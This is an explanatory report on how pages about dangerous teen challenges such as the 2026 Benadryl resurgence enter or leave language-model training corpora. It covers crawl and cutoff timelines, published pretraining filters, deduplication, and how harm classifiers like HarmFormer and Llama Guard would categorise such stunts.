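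Recent events also have fewer pages about them. People keep writing about a challenge for years, in follow-up stories, medical papers and school newsletters. If a model's training data ends a month after an outbreak, it includes the first news reports but none of the later studies. This matters more for dangerous challenges because the first reports are the most likely to exaggerate the number of participants or repeat an unconfirmed claim of a death.

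*LLMLagBench* (2025), a later attempt to measure cutoffs from the outside, tests models on dated news events and looks for the points at which their answers get worse. Some models have two such points, so their knowledge seems to thin out in steps. For Google's Gemma 3, the measured points are February 2023 and May 2024, while the stated cutoff is August 2024. Claude 3 Haiku's only measured point is January 2023, seven months before its stated cutoff, but Claude 3 Opus's later point matches its stated cutoff exactly. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones in the table above may behave differently.

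Asking a model for its training cutoff doesn't give a reliable date. *LLMLagBench* lists the developer's stated cutoff and the model's own answer for eight models, and all eight answers were too early. Claude 3 Opus's answer was 2021, about two years before the date Anthropic gives.

Some developers do warn users that a model's knowledge is more current in some subjects than in others. Google DeepMind cautions that Gemini 3.8 Flash has a cutoff of March 2026, but that its knowledge of some subjects may end in January 2025. The company doesn't list those subjects, so outsiders can't tell whether teenage drug misuse is one of them.

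Anthropic publishes two dates for each model. The training data cutoff is when the data ends, and the "reliable" cutoff is the date through which Anthropic estimates the model's knowledge is most extensive. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a reliable cutoff of February 2025, though Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives its training data cutoff as July 2025. For Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, both dates fall in the same month. Anthropic may have become better at adding recent material, but coverage of the final weeks must still be thinner than coverage of the year before, and an outside measurement would be more convincing than Anthropic's estimate.

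### A timeline of the 2026 Benadryl resurgence

The dates below run from the Washington alert to the first models that could have trained on it.

| Date in 2026 | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | Teenage cases rise in Washington State | Posts about taking the drug are circulating |
| 10 to 23 April | Common Crawl's April crawl | It misses the alert, unless the crawler visited on the last day |
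| 23 April | The alert | Other sites begin to repeat it |
| 30 April | Cutoff of GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own crawler could have found the alert |
| 8 to 21 May | Common Crawl's May crawl | It captures the alert or a copy |
| 25 May | Release of the May archive | Developers can start to process it |
| During May | Cutoff of Claude Opus 5 | Some of its data dates from after the alert |
| 2 to 18 June | Common Crawl's June crawl | It captures early coverage of the national advisory |
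| 24 July | Release of Claude Opus 5 | This is the first public model that could have trained on the alert |
| 1 September | Release of Claude Fable 5.1 | It could also have trained on the national advisory |
| 3 September | Announcement of GPT-6 Astra | It could have trained on the alert, but not on the advisory |

GPT-6 Astra has the earliest cutoff after the alert, but Claude Opus 5 was released almost six weeks before Astra, 92 days after the alert.

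Opus 5 probably did not get the alert through Common Crawl, because the May archive came out 60 days before the model did. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 took about 56 days to train, and a run of that length would have left four days for filtering the text and testing the model. Anthropic has far more computing power and could have trained faster, but it more likely collected recent pages itself and added them late in training. Developers often save some data for a last stage, which lets them update a model without starting again.

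Evidence that a model could have trained on a page is also much weaker than evidence that it did. A crawler had to find the page, the filters had to keep it and the developer had to include it in the final mix. Even then, a model may retain nothing from a page that appeared only once in its training data. One test would be to ask Opus 5, with web search off, how many teenage diphenhydramine cases Washington Poison Center handled each month in early 2026. The correct answer, 52, would be good evidence that the training data included the alert or a copy of it, especially if the model also gave the 2025 figure of 32. A wrong answer would prove little. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

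A model with a May training cutoff could not include the national advisory of 12 June. On these dates, the first model that could include it is Claude Fable 5.1, which came 81 days after the advisory, provided that its June data extends past the 12th. Common Crawl's June crawl ended on 18 June, so it had six days to collect the coverage. Some stories appeared late in that period, such as PhillyVoice's *More teens are getting hospitalized for trying to get high on Benadryl* (2026), published on 17 June. A corpus that stopped with that crawl would hold little about the advisory and nothing about later events.

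### The 2020 wave is already in the data

This delay did not affect the challenge itself. The FDA issued its first Benadryl warning in September 2020, more than four years before the earliest cutoff in the table of models. Dozens of crawls since then could have collected the warning, the news stories and the forum threads. If each crawl had a 10% chance of capturing a given page, almost every page that stayed online would be in at least one archive by now.

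The number of pages about the challenge has also grown between waves. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Intentional Benadryl Misuse* reports that poison-centre calls about young people deliberately taking the drug were nearly zero before 2020 and rose sharply once the challenge appeared. The page covers the 2020 challenge, but its data run to 9 February 2026, and it was updated weeks before the Washington alert. In work released by the American Academy of Pediatrics in 2025, researchers urged parents and doctors to stay alert because challenge videos remain accessible long after they first spread.

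When the Benadryl challenge resurged in 2026, the models on the market had almost certainly been trained on text about it, including the drug's name and the effect teenagers wanted. Their training data did not include the news that cases were rising again. A model with a January 2025 cutoff would probably describe the challenge as a 2020 trend that returned in 2023, which could falsely reassure a parent who asked about it in June 2026.

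This also limits the effect of filtering only the newest crawl. Removing every Benadryl challenge page from the May 2026 archive would have little effect if the corpus also included archives from the previous five years. A developer would have to filter all of those archives and any licensed forum posts.

By contrast, a stunt with no history is not in any crawl at first, and it would take at least roughly three months for a released model to know of it. The laundry-pod cases more than doubled within days, so a fad like that could peak and fade before any model had trained on it. The delay also gives developers time to update their filters. Washington's alert came out two weeks before the May crawl began, so anyone filtering that crawl could have added diphenhydramine to a list of priority checks.

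### How to count challenge pages in a corpus

No published study seems to have counted challenge names in an open corpus, although the tools exist, so it is still unknown whether a typical corpus holds a hundred pages about the Benadryl challenge or a hundred thousand. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) searched ten corpora for duplicates, toxic language and personal information, but not for challenges. In 2024, Liu, Min and colleagues released infini-gram, a search engine that counts how often an exact phrase appears in corpora of trillions of words, usually in well under a second.

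A rough first count would therefore take an afternoon. A researcher would list known challenge names and their variants, such as "Benadryl challenge", "Benadryl TikTok challenge" and "#benadrylchallenge", and look each one up. This would count mentions, which outnumber pages because one news story may use the phrase five times.

Looser searches would find more relevant pages, but also more irrelevant ones. Allergists use the word "challenge" for a supervised test in which a patient eats a suspected allergen, and they keep antihistamines such as Benadryl at hand in case of a reaction. A search for pages containing both "Benadryl" and "challenge" would therefore return many pages from allergy clinics. A search for "blue whale" would return pages about the animal.

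Somebody would then have to sort a random sample of pages into the five kinds described earlier. If two people sorted 200 pages and found that 60% were reporting pages, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, which is small enough to test the guess that written pages lean towards reporting.

Pages that describe a stunt without naming it are harder to count. One option is to run a second search on the description, such as for pages that mention teenagers, Benadryl and hallucinations together, and check how far the results of the two searches overlap. Suppose the search by name finds 200 relevant pages, the search by description finds 150, and 100 pages are in both. The name search found 100 of the 150 described pages, or two-thirds, so the total is probably around 200 ÷ ⅔ = 300. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. The method assumes that the searches are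 independent, and they probably aren't, because a long news story is likely to appear in both. The true total would then be higher than 300.

Searching page addresses is an easier way to follow a challenge over time. According to Archivarix, a web-archiving service, each monthly Common Crawl archive has a free index that shows whether and when the crawler captured a given address. Looking up the Washington alert in the May index would show whether one of the inferred steps in the timeline is correct. News sites tend to put the headline in the address, so searching the full index for addresses containing "benadryl-challenge" would give a monthly count from 2020 onwards. The count would miss pages with uninformative addresses, such as most PDFs, but it would show roughly how soon after each wave the pages arrived.

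With a corpus available in both unfiltered and filtered versions, researchers could run the same searches on each to measure what share of challenge pages the filters removed. They could also hand-sort a sample from each version to see whether the filters had removed the instructions or the warnings.

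## Which published filters could remove a page about a challenge?

C4, FineWeb, Dolma and DataComp-LM are open corpora with unusually good documentation. Between them, their teams built filters for pornography, hate and badly formatted text, but none for dangerous stunts. These filters must still remove many pages about challenges, because they remove most of the web. DataComp-LM's team kept about 3 billion of about 200 billion pages, or 1.5%. Whether a page is kept depends mostly on its site, layout and style, and on how many copies of it exist. Clear instructions for a stunt are therefore probably about as likely to be kept as a warning, and sometimes more likely.

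Most pipelines check URLs first because this takes little compute, then run slower classifiers only on the remaining pages. Pipelines differ in when they remove duplicates. Dolma removes exact copies before filtering for quality or content, while FineWeb applies a first round of filtering rules before looking for copies.

### Blocked addresses

An address filter compares a page's web address with a list of banned sites and ignores the page's text. Several corpora use the UT1 blocklist, a set of themed lists from Université Toulouse 1 in France. Schools often use it to control which sites pupils can open, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), and its maintainer, Fabrice Prigent, updates it two or three times a week.

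*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a corpus whose filters FineWeb and DataComp-LM partly reuse. Its team chose ten of the UT1 lists. About 99% of the 4.6 million entries in those lists are adult sites, and most of the rest are phishing, dating and gambling sites. The team did not select UT1's list of drug sites, but that list would have removed few pages about the Benadryl challenge, since nobody would class a newspaper or a video platform as a drug site because of a few pages.

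Banning a site works for pornography because nearly every page on such a site is pornographic. Challenges have no sites of their own to ban, and appear on news sites, forums and video platforms among millions of harmless pages.

Address lists can also remove pages about challenges by accident. The RefinedWeb team tested its list on 832 million pages, and 0.73% of them matched. Some matches came from a few large, harmless sites, including pop-culture news sites and blogging platforms, which are likely places for a story about a viral stunt. The team took those sites off the list. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the opposite choice of knowingly blocking many harmless sites to catch more of the harmful ones, which raises recall and lowers precision.

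RefinedWeb's pipeline also checks for certain words in a page's address. Some words get the page banned wherever they appear in the address, while milder ones do so only if two of them appear together. A developer could easily add "benadryl-challenge" to such a list. But news sites often put headlines in their addresses, so the new rule would mostly remove news stories and warnings. It would miss a forum thread whose address is just a number.

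RefinedWeb excludes Reddit, Wikipedia and the US government's main archive of medical papers because other corpora already include them, not for safety reasons. This removes Reddit threads about misusing Benadryl, along with many of the medical studies about the harm it does.

### Blocked words

C4's pipeline discards any page that contains a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list originally kept such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined 100,000 of the removed pages for *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* and found that only 31% belonged to groups of largely sexual pages. Other groups covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics.

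"Benadryl" and "detergent" are not obscene, so a page about either challenge would pass the filter unless it also contained a listed word. "Sex" is on the list, so the filter would remove an article that debunked the condom challenge, a stunt the news media exaggerated, if the article mentioned sex education. But it would keep a short post that described the stunt without using any listed word.

The word filter is much more likely to remove long pages. Dodge and colleagues give the size of C4 with and without the filter. It removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or about 8%, but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens, or 21%. Tokens are the word pieces that models read. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed. A longer page has more chances to include a listed word, so a detailed news feature with reader comments is more likely to be lost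 than a three-paragraph post.

The word filter also removed 42% of the pages that a language model classed as African American English, compared with 6.2% of those it classed as White-aligned English. The dialect of a teenager's own post about a challenge may therefore affect whether the filter removes it. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web text.

Some later teams moved away from this method. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a filter that checks only the page's address for words from the same list. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe several rules they borrowed from C4, which do not include the word list.

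### Language and layout rules

Language filters estimate how likely a page is to be in the target language. C4's pipeline keeps a page only if the estimated probability that it is in English is at least 99%, while FineWeb's requires a score of 65%. Either would remove a Spanish-language warning along with Spanish-language instructions. The stricter threshold could also exclude short English posts full of hashtags and slang, because they contain little ordinary English.

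Layout rules remove pages that don't look like normal prose. C4's pipeline deletes lines that have fewer than three words or don't end in a punctuation mark, and discards pages with fewer than five sentences. FineWeb and Dolma use the rules DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model, which cover features such as length, symbols and repeated text.

FineWeb's team added three rules of its own, and it found them by experiment. It collected more than 50 statistics about two versions of an old crawl, one better than the other, and looked for values that were much more common in the worse version. This produced 16 candidate rules. The team then trained small models on the text that each rule left behind and kept the three rules that helped most. They discard a page if:

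- at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation,
- at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

Together, these rules removed about 22% of the remaining text. The team chose them because they improved scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, so removing dangerous pages would not have counted in a rule's favor.

The rules change the mix of pages about challenges, probably removing many participants' posts while leaving most instructions and reporting pages. Participants often post video clips, and the text around a clip is usually a caption, some hashtags and a few counters. RefinedWeb's pipeline deletes lines that contain a single word, lines that are mostly capitals and counters such as "3 likes". If the lines it flags make up more than 5% of a page's words, it discards the whole page. Newspaper articles and long forum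 posts rarely contain many such lines.

Among published filters, Dolma's rules for Reddit come closest to a filter for dangerous stunts. *Dolma* (2024) discarded posts that moderators had removed, as well as everything from 26,123 banned or adult forums. A moderator may well remove a post that encourages people to overdose on Benadryl, but the filter catches it only if the moderator acted before the archive copied the post. *Dolma* also dropped comments with fewer than three votes, which helps less because a dangerous post can be popular.

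### Learned quality scores

The next filter is a classifier that scores each page for quality. The DataComp-LM team trained fastText, a small and fast text classifier, on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text from ELI5, the plain-language explanations that Olmo 3's team also used, and from OpenHermes 2.5, which *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes as a synthetic set of instructions and answers for training assistants. The other half was a random sample of web pages. The classifier estimates how closely a page resembles the good examples, and the pipeline keeps the top 10%.

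The threshold is strict because models trained on the top 10% of pages averaged 41.0 on a set of 22 tests, compared with 38.7 for models trained on the top 20%.

FastText scores a page by its words and short phrases, so the score doesn't measure whether the page is true or safe. A well-written report that explains what a stunt is, what it does to the body and why doctors worry about it uses much the same phrases as an ELI5 answer, so it should score well. Clear instructions for the stunt should also score well, as with Olmo 3's classifier.

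A plain news report may do worse than either. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) recreated this type of classifier and examined pages that the classifier gave a 0% chance of being high quality. Many were well written and informative. The classifier probably misjudged them because the random web pages used as bad examples included plenty of good ones. A classifier trained this way learns to give lower scores to text that reads like the ordinary web, and news stories make up a large part of it.

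FineWeb-Edu, a smaller version of FineWeb, defines quality differently. Penedo and colleagues asked a language model to rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, focusing on what children learn in primary and middle school. They then trained a smaller model to imitate the ratings and kept pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. The filter raised the share of pages about education and history and lowered the share about entertainment. It would almost certainly remove a celebrity news story about a stunt, but it might keep a poison centre's explanation of how antihistamines affect the heart.

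Such filters are now common. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines DataComp-LM's classifier with a second classifier trained partly on examples of high educational value. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) uses a classifier as its last stage to separate informative pages from promotional or shallow ones.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents an open model, shows how much text such filters remove. Duplicate removal cut Reflection's English web text from 100.8 trillion tokens to 47.0 trillion, layout rules cut it to 14.9 trillion, and a quality classifier cut it to 6.7 trillion, less than 7% of the original.

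Reflection also tested older classifiers on a small set of clearly good and clearly bad pages. Each classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a random good page above a random bad one, so guessing would score 0.5. DataComp-LM's classifier scored 0.65, FineWeb-Edu's 0.52 and Reflection's own 0.91. Reflection chose the pages and made the set deliberately difficult, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary text.

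That test included "well-written documents on taboo subject matter". These presumably counted as good, since the aim was to judge quality separately from topic. If so, a quality classifier that did better on the test would be more likely to keep a well-written page about a stunt. Reflection then repeats its best pages up to about twice in training, which could give such a page extra weight.

### Toxicity and adult-content classifiers

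Toxicity classifiers mainly detect rudeness rather than dangerous content. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes one that detects obscene language, threats, insults and identity-based hate. It is designed to imitate Perspective API, a widely used tool for scoring online comments, and its scores had a correlation of 0.8 with Perspective's.

The RefinedWeb team used Perspective API to estimate how much toxic text its corpus contained. The team cautions that the tool's definition of toxicity covers "rude or disrespectful" content but not harmfulness. A polite recipe for NyQuil chicken would therefore get a low toxicity score, lower than a parent's angry reply that only an idiot would eat it.

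Dolma's pipeline has two classifiers of this kind, one for hate and one for sexual or obscene content. The team trained both on online comments that people had labelled for toxicity. The pipeline scores each sentence separately, deletes those that score too high, and keeps the rest of the page. In the exchange about NyQuil chicken, the pipeline might well delete the parent's warning and leave the recipe.

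The team compared two classifier thresholds. A threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text, while 0.0004 removed between 29% and 35%. The stricter threshold produced better models, but the team chose the looser one because the stricter one would have left too little text to reach the target size. Neither would reliably catch stunts, because the classifiers were trained to recognise other kinds of content.

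FineWeb's documented steps do not include a toxicity classifier. The RefinedWeb team avoided one because earlier studies found that such classifiers remove too much text from and about minorities. That finding is also a good reason to be cautious with a stunt classifier, which could easily learn to treat teenage slang as a sign of danger.

### Removal of duplicates

Exact duplicates are easy to find because software turns each page into a short code, and identical pages get identical codes. Dolma's documentation gives an example of duplication: a news article that appears in several online newspapers.

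Near-duplicates take more work. FineWeb's pipeline breaks each page into overlapping five-word sequences and computes 112 numbers from them, arranged in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. Let *s* be the similarity of the two pages, meaning the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either. Each number matches with probability *s*, so the chance that the pipeline treats the pages as duplicates is

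1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴.

Suppose a news agency sends out a 400-word warning about a challenge. If a newspaper prints it with 100 words of its own, the two texts have a similarity of about 0.8, and the pipeline has a 92% chance of detecting the match. If the newspaper adds 400 words, the similarity falls to about 0.5 and the chance to 5%. The pipeline therefore removes most lightly edited copies of a warning but keeps most articles that add much more of their own reporting.

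Removing duplicate text can change the balance between warnings and descriptions. Suppose forty newspapers print the same agency warning and ten forum users describe the stunt in their own words. The web then has four warnings for every description, but if the pipeline removes all the extra copies, the corpus has one warning and ten descriptions. No published count shows how often this happens, but many sites copy official warnings word for word.

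Some pipelines also remove passages that are repeated across pages. The RefinedWeb pipeline removes exact repeats of at least 50 tokens, or about 40 words, and the Dolma pipeline removes repeated paragraphs. Many news stories about poisonings end with the same few lines of advice and a telephone number. If a pipeline removes those lines but keeps the rest of the story, the model trains on an account of the stunt without the advice.

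FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl, so a page that stays online for years can appear in the corpus dozens of times. The team first tried removing duplicates across all 96 crawls at once, but this deleted up to 90% of the oldest crawls, and in the crawl the team examined, the text that survived was worse than the text that was removed. Health agencies tend to leave their warnings up, while platforms and teenagers delete posts, so FineWeb may contain more repeated warnings than repeated posts, though this is a guess.

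Which copy of a duplicated page a pipeline keeps also matters, because the version on a poison centre's own site is more likely to be complete and correct. FineWeb's pipeline keeps one at random, while Reflection's ranks pages by source and quality and removes the lower-ranked one. A developer could use a similar ranking to keep the poison centre's version.

### One news story, stage by stage

The following story is invented. It reports a stunt with a household object and does not explain how to do it.

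> Doctors at Millbrook General Hospital treated two teenagers for hand injuries on Tuesday. Both had tried the "colander challenge", a stunt that spread on social media this month. They are recovering at home. "These videos look funny, but they can end in surgery," one surgeon said. The local school district has written to parents about the trend. Anyone with a serious injury should go to an emergency department.

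Suppose a local newspaper publishes it as a complete page. No single corpus uses all of the stages below.

| Stage | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked addresses | Kept | The newspaper is not an adult, gambling or phishing site |
| Blocked words (C4) | Kept | The story contains no obscene words |
| Language and layout | Kept | It has 69 words of English in six full sentences |
| Quality score (DataComp-LM) | Probably dropped | It reads like ordinary news, and only the top 10% of pages stay |
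| Quality score (FineWeb-Edu) | Almost certainly dropped | It teaches very little |
| Toxicity classifiers (Dolma) | Kept | It is polite |
| Duplicate removal | Kept, unless other sites ran it | Only one copy of a shared story stays |

The story would therefore probably be in C4, Dolma and the main version of FineWeb, but not in DataComp-LM's final dataset or FineWeb-Edu. The stunt affects neither decision, so an equally short report about a flower show would probably be in the same datasets.

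The story passes some of these filters narrowly. It would fail C4's five-sentence minimum if an editor cut two sentences, and the Gopher rules' 50-word minimum if an editor cut more than 19 words. One swear word in a reader's comment could remove the page from C4. FineWeb's rule on short lines could also remove the page if the text-extraction software picked up a long menu of short links.

Suppose a forum user explains the same stunt in five clear paragraphs. That post would pass every stage that the news story passed. DataComp-LM's classifier would also be more likely to keep it, because it answers a question in plain language. If the classifier kept the post and rejected the news story, the corpus would contain the instructions but not the report of the injuries.

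This is a prediction based on how the classifier works, and it would be easy to test. GneissWeb reused DataComp-LM's classifier, so outsiders can run it. A researcher could collect real reports, warnings and instructions about the same challenges and compare their scores. The comparison would need to control for length, since instructions and news briefs may differ in length as well as content.

### "Not documented" and "not done"

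The table lists the kinds of harmful or unwanted content that each team says it filters.

| Dataset or model | Categories in the documentation | Would any cover a dangerous stunt? |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | Obscene and offensive words | Only if the page contains a listed word |
| RefinedWeb | Adult, dating, gambling, phishing and hate sites, and a few others | No |
| Dolma | Hate, sexual or obscene content, personal data, banned Reddit forums | Only Reddit posts that moderators removed or that came from banned forums |
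| FineWeb | Adult sites, email and IP addresses | No |
| DataComp-LM | Sites on the UT1 lists, obscene words in addresses | No |
| Olmo 3 | Spam and adult sites | No |
| Beam | Sexual content, personal data | No |

For some of these datasets, a category's absence from the published filters is good evidence that no filter for it exists. The FineWeb and Dolma teams have released their code, so anyone can check what it removes. The DataComp-LM team also acknowledges in its datasheet that its lists of banned sites and words "may still let in content that is harmful".

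When a leading laboratory doesn't mention a classifier for dangerous stunts, that is much weaker evidence that it doesn't have one. Penedo and colleagues observe that developers often treat their methods for preparing training data as trade secrets. A company could also say that it filters "harmful content" and mean only a few categories. For example, OpenAI writes in its 2025 model card for the open gpt-oss models that it filtered the training data for harmful content, especially biological hazards, but this description is too broad to show whether the filter covered stunts.

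Developers also have reasons not to filter out text about stunts. Much of it is useful, and removing it could leave a model unable to recognise a challenge when a worried parent asks about it. Many developers instead train the finished model to refuse dangerous requests, as Reflection does with Beam.

*A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes combining address lists, word lists and classifiers as a way to remove harmful text before training. The open corpora already use all three in some form. The combination would catch a page about a challenge only if somebody also added challenge names to the lists or examples of dangerous instructions to the classifier's training data.

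Reflection is more open about this than most developers. In its report, it says that it removed sexual content and personal data from Beam's training text, and that future filtering will include "tailored proactive detection for individual harms". That wording implies that Beam's training data had no such filter. Reflection does not name the harms, so they may not include dangerous stunts.

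## How well do harm classifiers recognise such pages, especially new ones?

Nobody appears to have published a text classifier trained to find dangerous challenges. A developer would probably start with a harm classifier, a model that labels text as harmful or not, often by category of harm. The best-documented one for web pages covers self-inflicted harm, but its developers checked that category against only 12 human-labelled harmful pages. Several widely used alternatives have no category that clearly fits dangerous challenges. Nobody seems to have tested any of these classifiers on challenges that began after the classifiers were trained, and experiments with slang and disguised wording suggest that they would miss many pages.

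### Sorting three million pages

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) measured how much harmful text three corpora contain and built a filter for it. They use five categories of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as misinformation), sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. Each page gets one of three labels in each category. "Safe" pages have nothing to do with the harm, "topical" pages discuss it neutrally, and "toxic" pages promote it or explain how to do it.

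The topical label makes this scheme more useful for challenges than a split between harmful and harmless. With only two labels, a poison centre's page about Benadryl overdoses would be grouped either with harmless pages such as recipes or with posts urging teenagers to take the pills. For self-inflicted harm, topical pages include clinical guidelines and recovery programmes, while toxic pages include posts that romanticise suicide and instructions for substance abuse. The paper's example of a toxic page comes from a website about soundproofing, which is unlikely to be on any list of banned addresses.

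The team first wrote a prompt, called TTP, that asks OpenAI's GPT-4o model to label a page. To test it, they took a million random pages from Common Crawl and used a broader prompt to pick out about 50,000 that might involve harm. They then built a test set of 491 pages, including some unrelated ones. Two in-house experts labelled every page separately, then discussed their disagreements.

GPT-4o used this prompt to label three million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The team used some of these labels to train HarmFormer, a much smaller model that takes less compute to run on a whole crawl. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) also uses a classifier that scores pages for harmfulness.

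| Corpus | Self-inflicted harm, toxic | Self-inflicted harm, topical | All categories, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.9% | 0.4% | 4.1% |
| C4 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| FineWeb | 1.6% | 1.3% | 3.9% |

Mendu and colleagues found that FineWeb has a larger share of toxic self-harm pages than the raw crawl it came from. It also has a larger share of news and health pages and a smaller share of shopping sites. Rules that remove product listings and keep clear prose will raise the share of all clearly written pages, including those that give bad advice. This fits the earlier prediction that instructions for a stunt would pass FineWeb's filters, although the study did not test stunt instructions.

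Few of these pages can be about challenges. About 29,000 of the three million pages were labelled toxic for self-inflicted harm, and 91% of those involved extreme dieting or suicidal thoughts. The remaining pages, roughly 2,600, cover everything else, including instructions for misusing drugs. Some may describe challenges, but the team did not count how many.

### Ten right out of seventeen

On the experts' test set, TTP had a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.83 for toxic self-inflicted harm. The set contained only 12 such pages, so TTP must have found 10 of them and wrongly flagged seven others. Because these numbers are small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 0.55 to 0.95 for recall and 0.36 to 0.78 for precision. The team also refined the prompt to improve its score on this test set, so TTP may do worse on other pages.

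HarmFormer's results look much better, with precision and recall both at 0.88 for self-inflicted harm. But TTP, rather than people, labelled the test pages, so these scores measure how closely HarmFormer's labels match TTP's, including TTP's mistakes.

A rough correction for TTP's errors puts HarmFormer's true precision between 52% (0.88 × 0.59) and 64%. This assumes that TTP is right about 59% of the pages it flags and that HarmFormer copies its right and wrong flags equally well. The higher figure also assumes that HarmFormer is right about every page that it flags and TTP does not. HarmFormer's recall would be around 73% (0.88 × 0.83), or higher if it also caught harmful pages that TTP missed.

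An outside test also suggests that HarmFormer's original scores are too high. On a public OpenAI test set of 1,680 texts, its precision across all harms was 0.64, compared with 0.88 on the team's own test. Its recall was 0.84, about the same as on the team's test. The OpenAI texts are much shorter than web pages, which could explain some of the drop in precision.

TTP also works much better with the model it was written for. With GPT-4o it found 79% of toxic pages across all categories. With the same prompt, Google's Gemini 2 Flash found 55%, and a smaller version of DeepSeek's R1 found 3%. A developer who upgrades the model behind a classifier therefore has to test the prompt again.

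These errors make the 0.9% figure for Common Crawl uncertain. TTP wrongly flagged seven (1.5%) of the 479 test pages that were not toxic self-harm pages. At that rate, false alarms alone would have exceeded 0.9% of Common Crawl pages. The test set was unusually difficult, with 38 topical self-harm pages, so TTP must make fewer mistakes on ordinary pages. Nobody knows how many fewer, so the true share of toxic pages could be well below 0.9%.

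### Why news reports cause false alarms

Most of HarmFormer's false alarms were reporting pages. A news story about a Benadryl overdose and a post encouraging one use many of the same words for the drug, the dose, the hallucinations and the teenagers' ages. They differ in purpose, which may show in only a few phrases, such as "doctors warn" or "you have to try this". A classifier that relies mainly on topic will flag both.

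TTP also mislabelled some reporting pages as toxic, especially in the hate and violence category. HarmFormer was trained on TTP's labels, so it learned the same error. Fixing this would require correcting the labels on reporting pages, since more training data of the same kind would not help.

The effect on a corpus is less bad than the precision figure suggests. Suppose a crawl has 700 pages that report on or warn about a challenge ("warning pages") and 100 that give instructions for it. A filter removes 140 of the warning pages and 80 of the instruction pages. Its precision is only 36%, but the corpus now has 560 warning pages and 20 instruction pages, so the ratio between them has risen from seven to one to 28 to one. The filter would make the balance worse only if it removed a larger share of the warning pages than of the instruction pages.

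Long pages are another difficulty because HarmFormer takes in at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 770 words. A developer has to cut longer pages short or split them. If a forum thread is cut short, the classifier could miss instructions in the twentieth reply. Splitting a page can separate a description of the stunt from its warning, as it can in retrieval.

Even a perfect version of this classifier would keep some risky pages, because its labels depend on the writer's intent. A news story that gives the exact dose, for example, would count as topical. Under Ofcom's guidance, content can be harmful even if the person posting it means well. Most of the Blue Whale videos described earlier were meant as warnings but gave too much detail.

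Mendu and colleagues also found that neutral text can lead a model to produce harmful text. They had six language models continue the openings of passages from web pages. When the opening was safe or topical, the models produced toxic text about 12% of the time. The rate was highest for self-inflicted harm, at 15%, among the five categories. The team chose where to cut each passage to make a toxic continuation as likely as possible, and the models had not been trained as assistants, so ordinary users would see lower rates.

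### Which category would a stunt fall into?

Most safety classifiers are made for chatbot conversations. A developer could run one on web pages, but it would need a category that covers stunts. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) collected 174 category definitions from 17 classifiers, benchmarks and policies, as they stood in August 2026, to see whether any covered a child who tells a chatbot about abuse. They found none that did. Their collection is equally useful for checking which category a stunt would fall under.

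Many definitions of self-harm, the obvious category for dangerous challenges, depend on intention. Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety classifiers, covers text that encourages "acts of intentional self-harm". A teenager who takes Benadryl on a dare swallows the pills intentionally but doesn't intend to be harmed, so it is unclear whether this wording covers the dare. Egal and Taskin list the same 14 categories for versions 3 and 4, so the ambiguity remains in the newer version.

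MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, has a self-harm rule that leaves out most stunts. Its standard allows a chatbot to encourage a risky activity if self-harm is not the aim, and gives smoking and extreme sports as examples. By that reasoning, a chatbot could suggest a choking game as a thrill without breaking the rule.

Both systems also have a category for specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice. According to *LLaMA Guard 4*, a reference page from the Qatari research institute QCRI, Llama Guard's version includes responses that "indicate dangerous activities or objects are safe". This would cover a post that called a stunt harmless, but teenagers often share stunts because they are dangerous. The MLCommons category allows advice that comes with a disclaimer, so a post that says "do not try this at home" might be allowed.

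OpenAI's moderation tool has 13 categories, including one for content that encourages or explains self-harm and one for instructions for illicit acts. The illicit category may miss challenges that involve taking an allergy medicine or putting a coin near a socket at home, because both acts are legal. The violence category covers content that depicts physical injury, so it might fit a news story about a burned teenager better than the instructions that led to the burn.

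The table shows how three stunts fit the published definitions. It does not show test results.

| Classifier or standard | Overdose dare | Choking game | Electrical stunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Self-harm, if a dare counts as intentional | Self-harm, if a dare counts as intentional | None, unless the text calls it safe |
| MLCommons | None, unless the text calls it safe | None, unless the text calls it safe | None, unless the text calls it safe |
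| OpenAI moderation | Self-harm instructions, on a broad reading | Self-harm instructions, on a broad reading | None that clearly fits |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | Dangerous content | Dangerous content | Dangerous content |
| HarmFormer | Self-inflicted harm, as substance abuse | Probably self-inflicted harm | Unclear |

ShieldGemma covers dares, suicide methods and bombs because its definition includes any content that harms oneself or others. A category this broad is less likely to exclude a stunt, but a developer can't tell from a flag which of the three a page is about.

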